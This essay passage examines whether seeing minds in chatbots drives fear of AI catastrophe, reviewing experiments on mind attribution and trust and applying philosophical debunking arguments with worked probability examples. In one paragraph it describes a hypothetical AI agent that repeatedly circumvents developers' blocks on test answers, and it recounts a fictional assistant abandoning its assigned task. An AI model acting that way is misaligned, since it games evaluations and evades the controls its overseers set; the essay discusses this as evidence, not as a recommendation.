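Oliver Jacobs, who led the exposure experiments, also studied why some people see more mind in chatbots than others do. His 2025 thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, reports that loneliness predicted how much feeling people attributed to language models, though the relationship depended on how much they had used such models before. Loneliness did not predict how much agency they attributed. It may therefore help explain why someone grieves for a Replika companion, but it is a poor explanation for fear of an AI takeover.

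Jacobs also found that exposure to language models led people to rate their own agency and experience more highly, but to think of these qualities as less uniquely human. Hofstadter also came to think people were less special, but his opinion of the human mind fell.

### What people hear about chatbots

People also get ideas about chatbots from advertisements, news stories and friends. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants watched a video that presented language models as companions, tools or machines, or watched no video. They then rated how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings for both thinking and feeling than everyone else. The machine and tool videos changed attitudes, a category that included trust and confidence in using the models,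 but not beliefs about the models' minds.

A company can therefore make its product seem more like a mind before customers use it. Making it seem less like one may be harder. Bender and other critics want people to describe chatbots as machines. The machine video did roughly that but did not lower the ratings, possibly because people already rated the models' feelings so low that the ratings could not fall much further.

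News stories may have less effect than such videos. Stone gave people a news story that described a language model in either human or computational terms, and found no difference in the mental capacities they attributed to ChatGPT. Assuming two equal groups, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so it could have missed a small effect. The result is mild evidence that a phrase such as "digital minds" in an open letter does less harm than the critics feared. But participants read only one story, while people saw months of coverage in 2023.

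The chatbot's wording is another possible influence. Bender blames the word "I" for part of the illusion. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 1,530 American adults respond to an imitation chatbot that called itself either "I" or "the system" and replied either in text alone or in both text and speech. The youngest adults, aged 18 to 26, had consistently lower scores in both comparisons and seem to have been less inclined to treat the system as human. A finding about the average user may therefore not hold for every age group.

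The evidence for the first link is fairly good. A few impressive replies can make people attribute more mind to a chatbot, at least briefly. But the evidence doesn't show that people need to talk to the chatbot for this to happen, or that their new ratings are wrong. Someone who learns that a chatbot can reason through a new puzzle has good reason to rate its reasoning more highly.

### Does seeing a mind make AI seem dangerous?

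No researchers seem to have published an experiment in which they changed how much of a mind people saw in a chatbot and then asked those people how likely an AI catastrophe was. In the closest work, Pauketat and colleagues measured whether people thought AI would be harmful.

They invented an assistant called Corion that does calculations and looks up information. In the first of four experiments, half the participants read that Corion acted independently and could turn itself on whenever it liked. In their version of the story, a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, and Corion turned itself on and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations. The other half read that Corion could do nothing on its own and had stayed off until someone needed it. In the second experiment, participants read either that Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze or that it felt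 nothing. The last two experiments combined these descriptions, presenting Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

Participants then rated statements about AI in general, such as that it may be harmful to future generations, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. The autonomy figures for the last two experiments were converted from the reported test statistics.

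| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 higher | not tested |
| 2 | 256 | not tested | 0.32 higher |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 higher | no clear effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 higher | no clear effect |

Autonomy raised perceived harm every time, but only slightly, and the effect was smallest in the largest experiment. Sentience raised it in one experiment but had no clear effect in the two larger ones that followed. One reason may be that people who read only about Corion's feelings also assumed it could act on its own. In the second experiment, the description of its feelings raised ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points out of 100. The third and fourth experiments stated whether Corion was autonomous, so participants had less need to guess. Pauketat and colleagues also suggest that news coverage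 after ChatGPT's release may have changed how people reacted in the third experiment.

If the first explanation is right, people fear a machine that acts for itself more than one that feels. Bostrom's argument depends on roughly this distinction. But Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an AI with both thoughts and emotions seemed scarier than one with only thoughts or only emotions. They found some signs of this in their third experiment and none in their fourth.

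The descriptions of sentience had a clearer effect on sympathy. Participants who read that Corion had feelings were generally more likely to say that AI systems deserve fair and respectful treatment. Lemoine reacted similarly when he promised to protect LaMDA.

#### How much a chat could add

The critics' story requires both links, so one can estimate the effect of a chat by multiplying them:

rise in perceived harm = (rise in perceived autonomy from the chat) × (rise in perceived harm for each point of autonomy)

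In the first Corion experiment, the description raised perceived autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100 and perceived harm by about 0.48 points on the 7-point scale, or roughly 0.008 points of harm for each point of autonomy. At that rate, a chat that raised perceived autonomy by 10 points would raise perceived harm by about 0.08 points.

This is only a rough guide, because it assumes the effect is proportional and uses reactions to an imaginary assistant to predict reactions to a real one. A small average could also hide a large effect on a few people. Ratings like these don't translate easily into probabilities either. For example, someone whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, might well give the same answer on a 7-point scale.

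People can also fear AI without seeing much of a mind in it. Pauketat and colleagues cite national surveys in which 48% of American adults agreed in 2023 that AI was a likely cause of human extinction. If the public thinks ChatGPT is about as sensitive as a rock, few of them can have agreed because they believed it had feelings. Concern was also widespread before ChatGPT existed. In 2021, 69% thought AI might harm people in the United States, 65% future generations and 51% themselves. These figures had risen by 2023.

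Mind attribution explains support for restrictions even less well. Participants who thought AI was more harmful were considerably more likely to support bans on advanced AI. Yet describing Corion as autonomous didn't increase support for bans in any of the three experiments that tested this. Describing it as sentient increased support in one experiment, reduced it in the next and had no effect in the last. An older study that Pauketat and colleagues cite found that describing a robot as autonomous made people more willing to halt robotics research, so the effect may depend on the machine or the wording.

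### Trust

People can also come to trust a machine that seems to have a mind, which might make them less worried. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) distinguishes the direct effect of a chatbot's human qualities on perceived risk from their effect through trust. The paper is about financial decisions, but the same distinction applies here. Humanlike replies might unsettle a user and also make them trust the chatbot more, and the two effects could cancel out.

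Colombatto and colleagues used a quiz to test trust. Participants guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their answer. The choices really came from earlier participants, so the researchers knew exactly how good the advice was. Participants switched 58% of the time when the advice contradicted their first answer. This didn't make them noticeably more accurate, because the advice was right about as often as they were.

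Participants who rated ChatGPT's intelligence highly were more willing to switch when it disagreed with them, while those who attributed more feeling to it were slightly less willing. Overall, people who thought it was more conscious said they trusted it more in general but did not follow its advice more often, so the trust people report in a machine can differ from how they act.

Trusting a machine's answer is different from trusting that the machine is safe. A person can believe that ChatGPT knows the population of Colombia and also fear what its successors will do. Thinking that it is intelligent could make someone both more willing to rely on it and more worried about it. The results do count against a simple version of the critics' argument, in which people see a mind and pull away, because these participants relied most on ChatGPT when they thought it was intelligent. The study can't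 show that the belief caused the reliance.

### A common cause

Even if people who attributed more mind to chatbots also gave higher AI catastrophe estimates, one belief need not have caused the other. Suppose GPT-4 solves a difficult problem well for a user. She may then rate its ability to plan more highly and also expect human-level AI sooner, which could raise her estimate of catastrophe. A survey would then find that people who saw more agency in GPT-4 gave higher catastrophe estimates, although its performance had caused both.

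Researchers could test whether a chatbot's manner raises fear by varying it while keeping the content of the replies the same. Half the participants would get answers from a chatbot that called itself "I" and spoke warmly, and half would get the same answers from one that called itself "the system". If the first group saw more of a mind in the chatbot and then gave higher estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, the difference would be due to manner alone, and critics could reasonably call that an error. If both groups raised their estimates by the same amount, the content of the answers would be a better explanation.

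The Corion experiments can't settle this, because participants were responding to a description of Corion's behavior. They read that it had turned itself on and abandoned its assigned task. It would be reasonable to worry about a real assistant that did this, since Bostrom and Russell warned about machines that choose their own goals over their users'. So the small rise in perceived harm is weak evidence that fluent text misled people into fear.

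### Impressions of agency and evidence of it

A chatbot can give an impression of agency by writing "I want to be free", but evidence of agency comes from conduct, such as working steadily towards a result and finding another way when blocked. One way to separate the two is to ignore everything a system has written to its users and look only at what it did. Almost nothing would be left of Roose's conversation with Bing, because Bing had only produced messages. A chess program's record would be nearly unchanged, since the program never claims to want anything but reliably steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does.

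The questionnaires on mind attribution mostly measure how capable of planning or choosing a system seems to people who have read a description or a few replies. These impressions can be too high or too low. A chatbot that writes about its secret ambitions may have no way to pursue any. A polite assistant with access to email and a company's computers could do a good deal of harm without ever sounding threatening, so the public's low ratings of AI agency would be no reason to think it safe.

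As an example of evidence from conduct, suppose developers give an AI agent a difficult test and block its access to the answers. The agent looks for a way around the block and finds one, and when the developers close it, the agent finds another. This would be good evidence of goal-directed behaviour in the sense that matters for Bostrom's argument, even if the agent had never written a friendly or threatening word. It wouldn't show that the agent wanted power or survival for its own sake. In 2023, Bengio's concern about AutoGPT was closer to relying on this kind of evidence than Roose's unease about Bing was, because AutoGPT could act on the internet.

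## Does a psychological cause undermine the estimate?

Suppose critics showed that a user came to fear AI because a chatbot's fluent replies gave her the impression of a mind. It isn't obvious that she should lower her estimate of the risk, because an explanation of her fear may not be evidence about what advanced AI will do. Philosophers who study when beliefs are justified have worked on this problem, mostly with examples from religion, morality and politics.

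### Causes and reasons

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of rejecting a claim merely because of how someone came to believe it. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) illustrates it with the speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from an agonising skin disease. Even if the speculation is right, rejecting those views requires finding a flaw in the reasons Marx gave for them. Similarly, Hinton's argument about how digital networks share knowledge would be no worse if he had thought of it in a gloomy mood.

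Every belief has causes, and some causes are also good reasons. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of his belief that Tom has a baby boy. He believes this because he remembers that the baby is named Owen, which is usually a boy's name. The memory both causes and justifies his belief. The objection "You only think AI is close because you watched GPT-4 write a program" may likewise describe a cause that is also a good reason.

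Other causes have no connection with the truth. Kahane calls such processes *off track*, and his plainest example is flipping a coin to decide what to believe. Most off-track processes are less random than that. A doting mother, for example, admires whatever her son does and would admire the opposite just as much. Once a person learns that her belief came from an off-track process, she is no longer justified in holding it on that basis.

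A *debunking argument* uses this point against a particular belief. In Kahane's version it has two premises:

- Causal premise: a certain process explains why the person holds the belief.
- Epistemic premise: that process is off track.

The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. In *Debunking arguments*, Korman finds arguments of this kind in debates about mathematics, colour, free will, religion and many other subjects.

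The causal premise requires the off-track process to explain the belief so fully that nothing connected with the truth contributed to it. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. If Marx's illness only drew his attention to something he had independent reason to believe, the argument fails. It fails for a similar reason against Carlsmith's estimate, which he seems to have reached before any chatbot unsettled him.

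Kahane thinks it might be enough for critics to show that their causal story is significantly more plausible than the alternative, that the belief came from a process that tracks the truth. They don't have to prove every detail, but they do have to make this case for each person or type of person. An explanation that fits Scott Pelley, the interviewer whom Bard left almost speechless, may not fit Bengio, who went looking for ChatGPT's failures.

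### What a successful debunking takes away

Suppose a thermometer on a wall reads 30 degrees. If a second, reliable thermometer beside it reads 15, that is evidence that the room isn't at 30 degrees. If we learn instead that the first thermometer has been stuck at 30 for years, we lose a reason to believe that the room is hot, but gain no evidence about its temperature. Philosophers call the second kind of discovery an *undercutting defeater* or, in Kahane's terms, an undermining one.

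Kahane calls debunking arguments purely negative, because showing that someone's belief is unjustified doesn't show that it is false or that the opposite belief is justified. A person who loses a reason for her AI catastrophe estimate should therefore return to the figure that her other evidence supports, just as someone who learns that a thermometer is stuck would judge the temperature from other evidence, such as the month and whether people are wearing coats. An estimate of zero would be an extremely confident claim about future machines, and the fact that fluent text misleads people doesn't support it.

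Suppose, for example, that in 2022 a user named Ruth gave a 10% chance to human-level AI within 20 years, and a 10% chance to a catastrophe if it came. Her overall estimate for a catastrophe by that route was therefore 1%. After a few weeks with GPT-4, she raised the first figure to 60% but left the second alone, because using the chatbot had taught her little about whether people could control a far more capable machine. Her overall estimate rose to 6%.

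A critic then persuades her that half of the rise in the first figure came from GPT-4's fluent manner, and the other half from programs it wrote that actually ran. The rise was 50 percentage points, so she keeps 25 of them:

corrected estimate = (0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50) × 0.10 = 0.035

Her estimate should be 3.5%. If the critic had persuaded her that the whole rise came from the chatbot's fluent manner, her estimate would return to 1%. This criticism can't take it below 1%, because neither of her original figures depended on the chatbot.

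The criticism also doesn't apply to anything she learned in other ways. Suppose that Ruth read Russell's book that summer and, persuaded by his argument, raised her estimate of the risk, if human-level AI arrives, from 10% to 20%. Her overall estimate would then have been 12%. Discounting half of the rise in the first figure would reduce it to 7% (0.35 × 0.20), and discounting all of the rise would reduce it to 2%, which is still twice her original estimate.

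Martin, also invented, had hardly thought about AI and would have said 1% if pressed. One evening he asked a chatbot about its secret wishes, it replied that it longed to be free, and he raised his estimate to 6%. He had no opinion about timelines or control, and his only reason for the increase was that the chatbot seemed to want something. If it would have written the same words whether or not it wanted anything, he has to give up the entire increase and return to 1%. Ruth, who also said 6% and had also been talking to a fluent chatbot, can keep 3.5%.

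Martin's 1% may not be worth much either if he would have picked it only because someone pressed him for a number. He would do better to form an estimate from scratch, probably by relying on people who have studied the question.

Martin also can't justify his 6% by reasoning carefully from the same impression. Kahane imagines a man with a strong urge to count the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his own grass is nothing special, so if he should count any grass, he should count all the grass in the world. The inference is reasonable, but the man's urge never gave him a reason to count any grass. Martin might similarly argue that if this chatbot wants to be free, its successors will too, and that they will be clever enough to free themselves. Each step could be sensible, but the conclusion would still depend on what he thought he saw that evening.

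### How large the discount should be

The critic's figure of one half was only an assumption. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) proposes a way to decide when to discount at all. It starts with a worry of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him that he might do so because of where he had studied.

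Ronald Dworkin thought someone in Cohen's position could "count it as a piece of luck" that his education had led him to the right answer. Vavova disagrees, arguing that a woman who learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that belief, even though what she learned is not about Maine.

Vavova's main example is an invented experiment. A participant watches a video, reads some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, and leaves convinced that the therapy works. The experimenters then write to her that hidden cues in the video pushed half the participants towards that conclusion, but they can't say whether she was one of them. She can't reasonably argue that because pet therapy works and she believes it does, she must have been in the half that the cues didn't influence.

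An experimenter might also have seen hidden cues somewhere, but that kind of bare possibility applies to every belief. The participant, by contrast, has a 50% chance of having misread the data. Under Vavova's principle, people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. "Independent" means that they can't use the disputed belief, or the arguments for it, to show that they were reliable.

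This gives one way to arrive at Ruth's discount. Suppose there is a 50% chance that her impression of GPT-4 was worthless, in which case she should still be at 10% for human-level AI within 20 years. If the impression was sound, she should be at 60%. Her figure should then be:

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

This is the same 35% as before, though here she doesn't know whether the impression misled her at all.

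A critic who tells chatbot users that they may have fallen for the ELIZA effect has shown only that they could be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make people more confident in answers that are no more accurate. Evidence like this makes an error probable for users who judged by length and polish, but it has much less bearing on a user who judged by whether the programs ran. Ruth can defend her impression by pointing out, if it is true, that she wrote the problems herself and decided beforehand what would count as success, but not by insisting that GPT-4 really was close to human level.

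To correct for an influence, users also need to know which way it pushed them. Vavova notes that in general people can't correct for an influence without knowing how it worked, and that the correction might raise their estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged. A user who only made small talk, as most judges did in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, might have underestimated the machine.

The comparison with Cohen is limited because Oxford gave him no evidence that the Harvard philosophers lacked, whereas a chatbot gives its users something to examine. So the fact that Ruth would believe otherwise if she had never opened ChatGPT doesn't by itself undermine her estimate, just as needing a telescope doesn't undermine an astronomer's conclusions.

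Learning that a belief has a psychological cause should often reduce confidence in it only slightly. The philosopher Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, considers a theist who learns that her faith is due to her religious upbringing. It can be reasonable for her to become slightly less confident that God exists, and Silva argues that such a discovery can by itself weaken her justification. Similarly, if evolution has influenced some moral beliefs more than others, Kahane expects that people should reduce their confidence in each belief in proportion to that influence.

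#### Agreement among the alarmed

The cause of a belief also matters to people who rely on someone else's judgement. Kahane quotes Derek Parfit's point that if evolution would have given everyone a certain attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that everyone has it is no reason to think it justified. Similarly, the more than 350 signatures on the extinction statement might impress an outsider, but they would be hardly better evidence than one signature if a single illusion had produced them all.

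According to Vavova, White thinks that learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief is worrying only because it points to disagreement with other intelligent people. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everybody, nobody would disagree, but everybody would still have reason to doubt their beliefs. So even if every chatbot user had become alarmed, their agreement wouldn't have ruled out a shared illusion. However, the signatories' views didn't all have the same cause. Russell had published his argument years before ChatGPT, and much of Hinton's argument concerned hardware.

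### Calm has causes too

People who defend the new alarm can answer that the earlier calm also had psychological causes. Bengio had worked in AI since 1986, and accepting the danger meant questioning the value of that work. Carlsmith, by contrast, found "just a blank" when he tried to imagine what an advanced AI would be like. Although he had already spoken to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, he had failed to picture a cleverer version that he could talk to.

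Kahane argues that anyone who cites an influence that doesn't track the truth against an opponent should first rule out a similar influence on their own side. For example, the philosopher Peter Singer suggests that people may think as they do about abortion and euthanasia because they grew up in a society long dominated by Christianity. Kahane points out that Nietzsche would have traced Singer's own utilitarianism to Christianity too.

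How well the answer works depends on what the critic had shown. If the critic said only that Ruth's alarm had a psychological cause, it fully answers the objection. Her calm had a psychological cause too, so having one is no reason to prefer the lower number. Her 6% is again as good as her reasons for it.

Evidence that GPT-4's manner distorted an estimate gives less reason to return to the earlier estimate if that one was distorted too. Suppose Ruth works in AI and has good reason to think she chose her original 10% because it was comfortable. She should then start from the figure she would have given in 2022 without a career at stake. Perhaps her notes from that year, on how quickly models were improving, support 30%. If GPT-4's manner caused half of the remaining rise to 60%, she should now be at 45%, and her estimate of catastrophe should be a tenth of that, 4.5%.

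If she has no such notes, and can say only that anything between 5% and 50% would have been defensible in 2022, then discounting the whole impression that GPT-4 made on her puts her estimate somewhere between 0.5% and 5%. The symmetry has then added uncertainty, because it has removed her reason for trusting the old figure without giving her a reason to trust the new one.

Using a chatbot is most likely to fully correct someone's calm about AI when that calm comes from a failure of imagination, because the chatbot can show them what they couldn't picture. If Ruth had put human-level AI far in the future only because she couldn't imagine a machine that held a conversation and wrote working programs, seeing one would remove her reason for doing so. But it wouldn't help her imagine how such a machine might escape anyone's control.

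Nor does exposing the causes of calm justify panic. Most people don't feel that they are going to die. Carlsmith says this feeling is hardly evidence, and asks whether the gut has been keeping up with the research on longevity. A calm that would be present whether or not there was any danger carries almost no information. Suppose a woman's other evidence puts a risk at 10%, and that she would feel calm 95% of the time if the danger were real and 99% of the time if it weren't. Feeling calm should take her to:

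(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 9.6%

If she later decides that her calm is worthless as evidence, she goes back up to 10%, the estimate based on her other evidence. Discounting her alarm would also return her to the estimate based on her other evidence.

#### Unequal influences

The two sets of causes don't affect everyone equally. A newspaper reader has no career in AI to protect, so a career stake can't explain why that reader was calm in 2022. Some people also have a stake in being worried. Carlsmith has worked on AI risk for a funder, and anyone in such a job would find it awkward to conclude that there was little to worry about. Bengio writes that his 20-month-old grandchild is very present in his thoughts. Love for a grandchild isn't evidence about AI, and it could make him more or less worried, since he also admits that on some days he wishes he could brush the thoughts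 aside. He asks people on both sides, himself included, to examine the feelings behind their certainty.

Career choice can inflate agreement within a profession even if no individual is biased. Kahane describes a similar suspicion about a thought experiment involving a machine that would give people any experiences they liked. Professional philosophers mostly agree that it refutes the view that only pleasure matters, but many undergraduates aren't convinced, and few of those become philosophers. In the same way, people who find the argument for AI risk persuasive are more likely to take jobs studying it, and people who think AI is too dangerous to build are less likely to take jobs building it. Agreement within either group is therefore weaker evidence than the number of people who agree would suggest.

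A wide range is a poor answer to how likely a catastrophe is, but it doesn't justify acting on the low end. Bengio recalls a disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard in 1939. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions.

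### Evidence that comes later

A belief can start without good reasons and later become justified. Kahane allows that a skin disease might have given Marx his view of alienation and then driven him to look for good reasons for it, and that those reasons kept him believing it. He distinguishes this from rationalisation, in which the bias also shapes the reasons.

The order in which Bengio came to his beliefs helps to tell the two apart. He accepted that control would be difficult while he was still calm, so the alarm of 2023 can't have caused that belief. There is more reason to suspect rationalisation in his later conclusion that nobody yet knew how to control an AI agent, but people who don't share his alarm can check it against the research.

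Kahane also asks why anyone would look for new support after losing their original reason for a belief. People normally look for further reasons because they already have some reason to think a claim is true. Martin no longer has any reason to look for support for 6% in particular. He still has reason to investigate the risk, because a catastrophe would matter so much, but he should be as willing to end up at 0.1% as at 10%.

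If he finds good evidence, he should apply it to the 1% estimate he would hold without the chatbot's talk of freedom, not to his current 6%. Suppose he learns something that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. That would raise an estimate of 1% to about 3%, and one of 6% to about 16%. If he starts from 6%, he will carry the original mistake through every later calculation, though very strong evidence would make the starting point unimportant.

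Ruth is in a better position, because the programming and mathematics results available by 2026 bear directly on how fast machines are improving, and polished prose earned no credit in those tests. She can now set aside her weeks with GPT-4 and still have good grounds for expecting very capable machines fairly soon. This doesn't show that she read the evidence well in 2023. If a proper trial later found that pet therapy worked, Vavova's participant could believe in it again, but she might still have been in the half that misread the data. The new results also give Ruth very little reason to change her other figure, the 10% risk if human-level AI comes, because that risk depends on whether people could control such AI, and mathematics scores are very weak evidence about that.
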